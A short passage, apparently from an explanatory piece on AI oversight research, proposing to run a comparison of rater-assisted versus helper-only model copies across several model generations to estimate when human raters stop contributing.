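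Running the experiment on several generations of model at once would keep the result useful for longer. If the assisted copy's lead over the helper-only copy shrinks steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, a company can estimate when its raters will stop contributing, even though the exact percentages will have changed by then. It could then repeat only that comparison for each new model, using fresh problems, and rerun the full experiment only when the kind of help changes.
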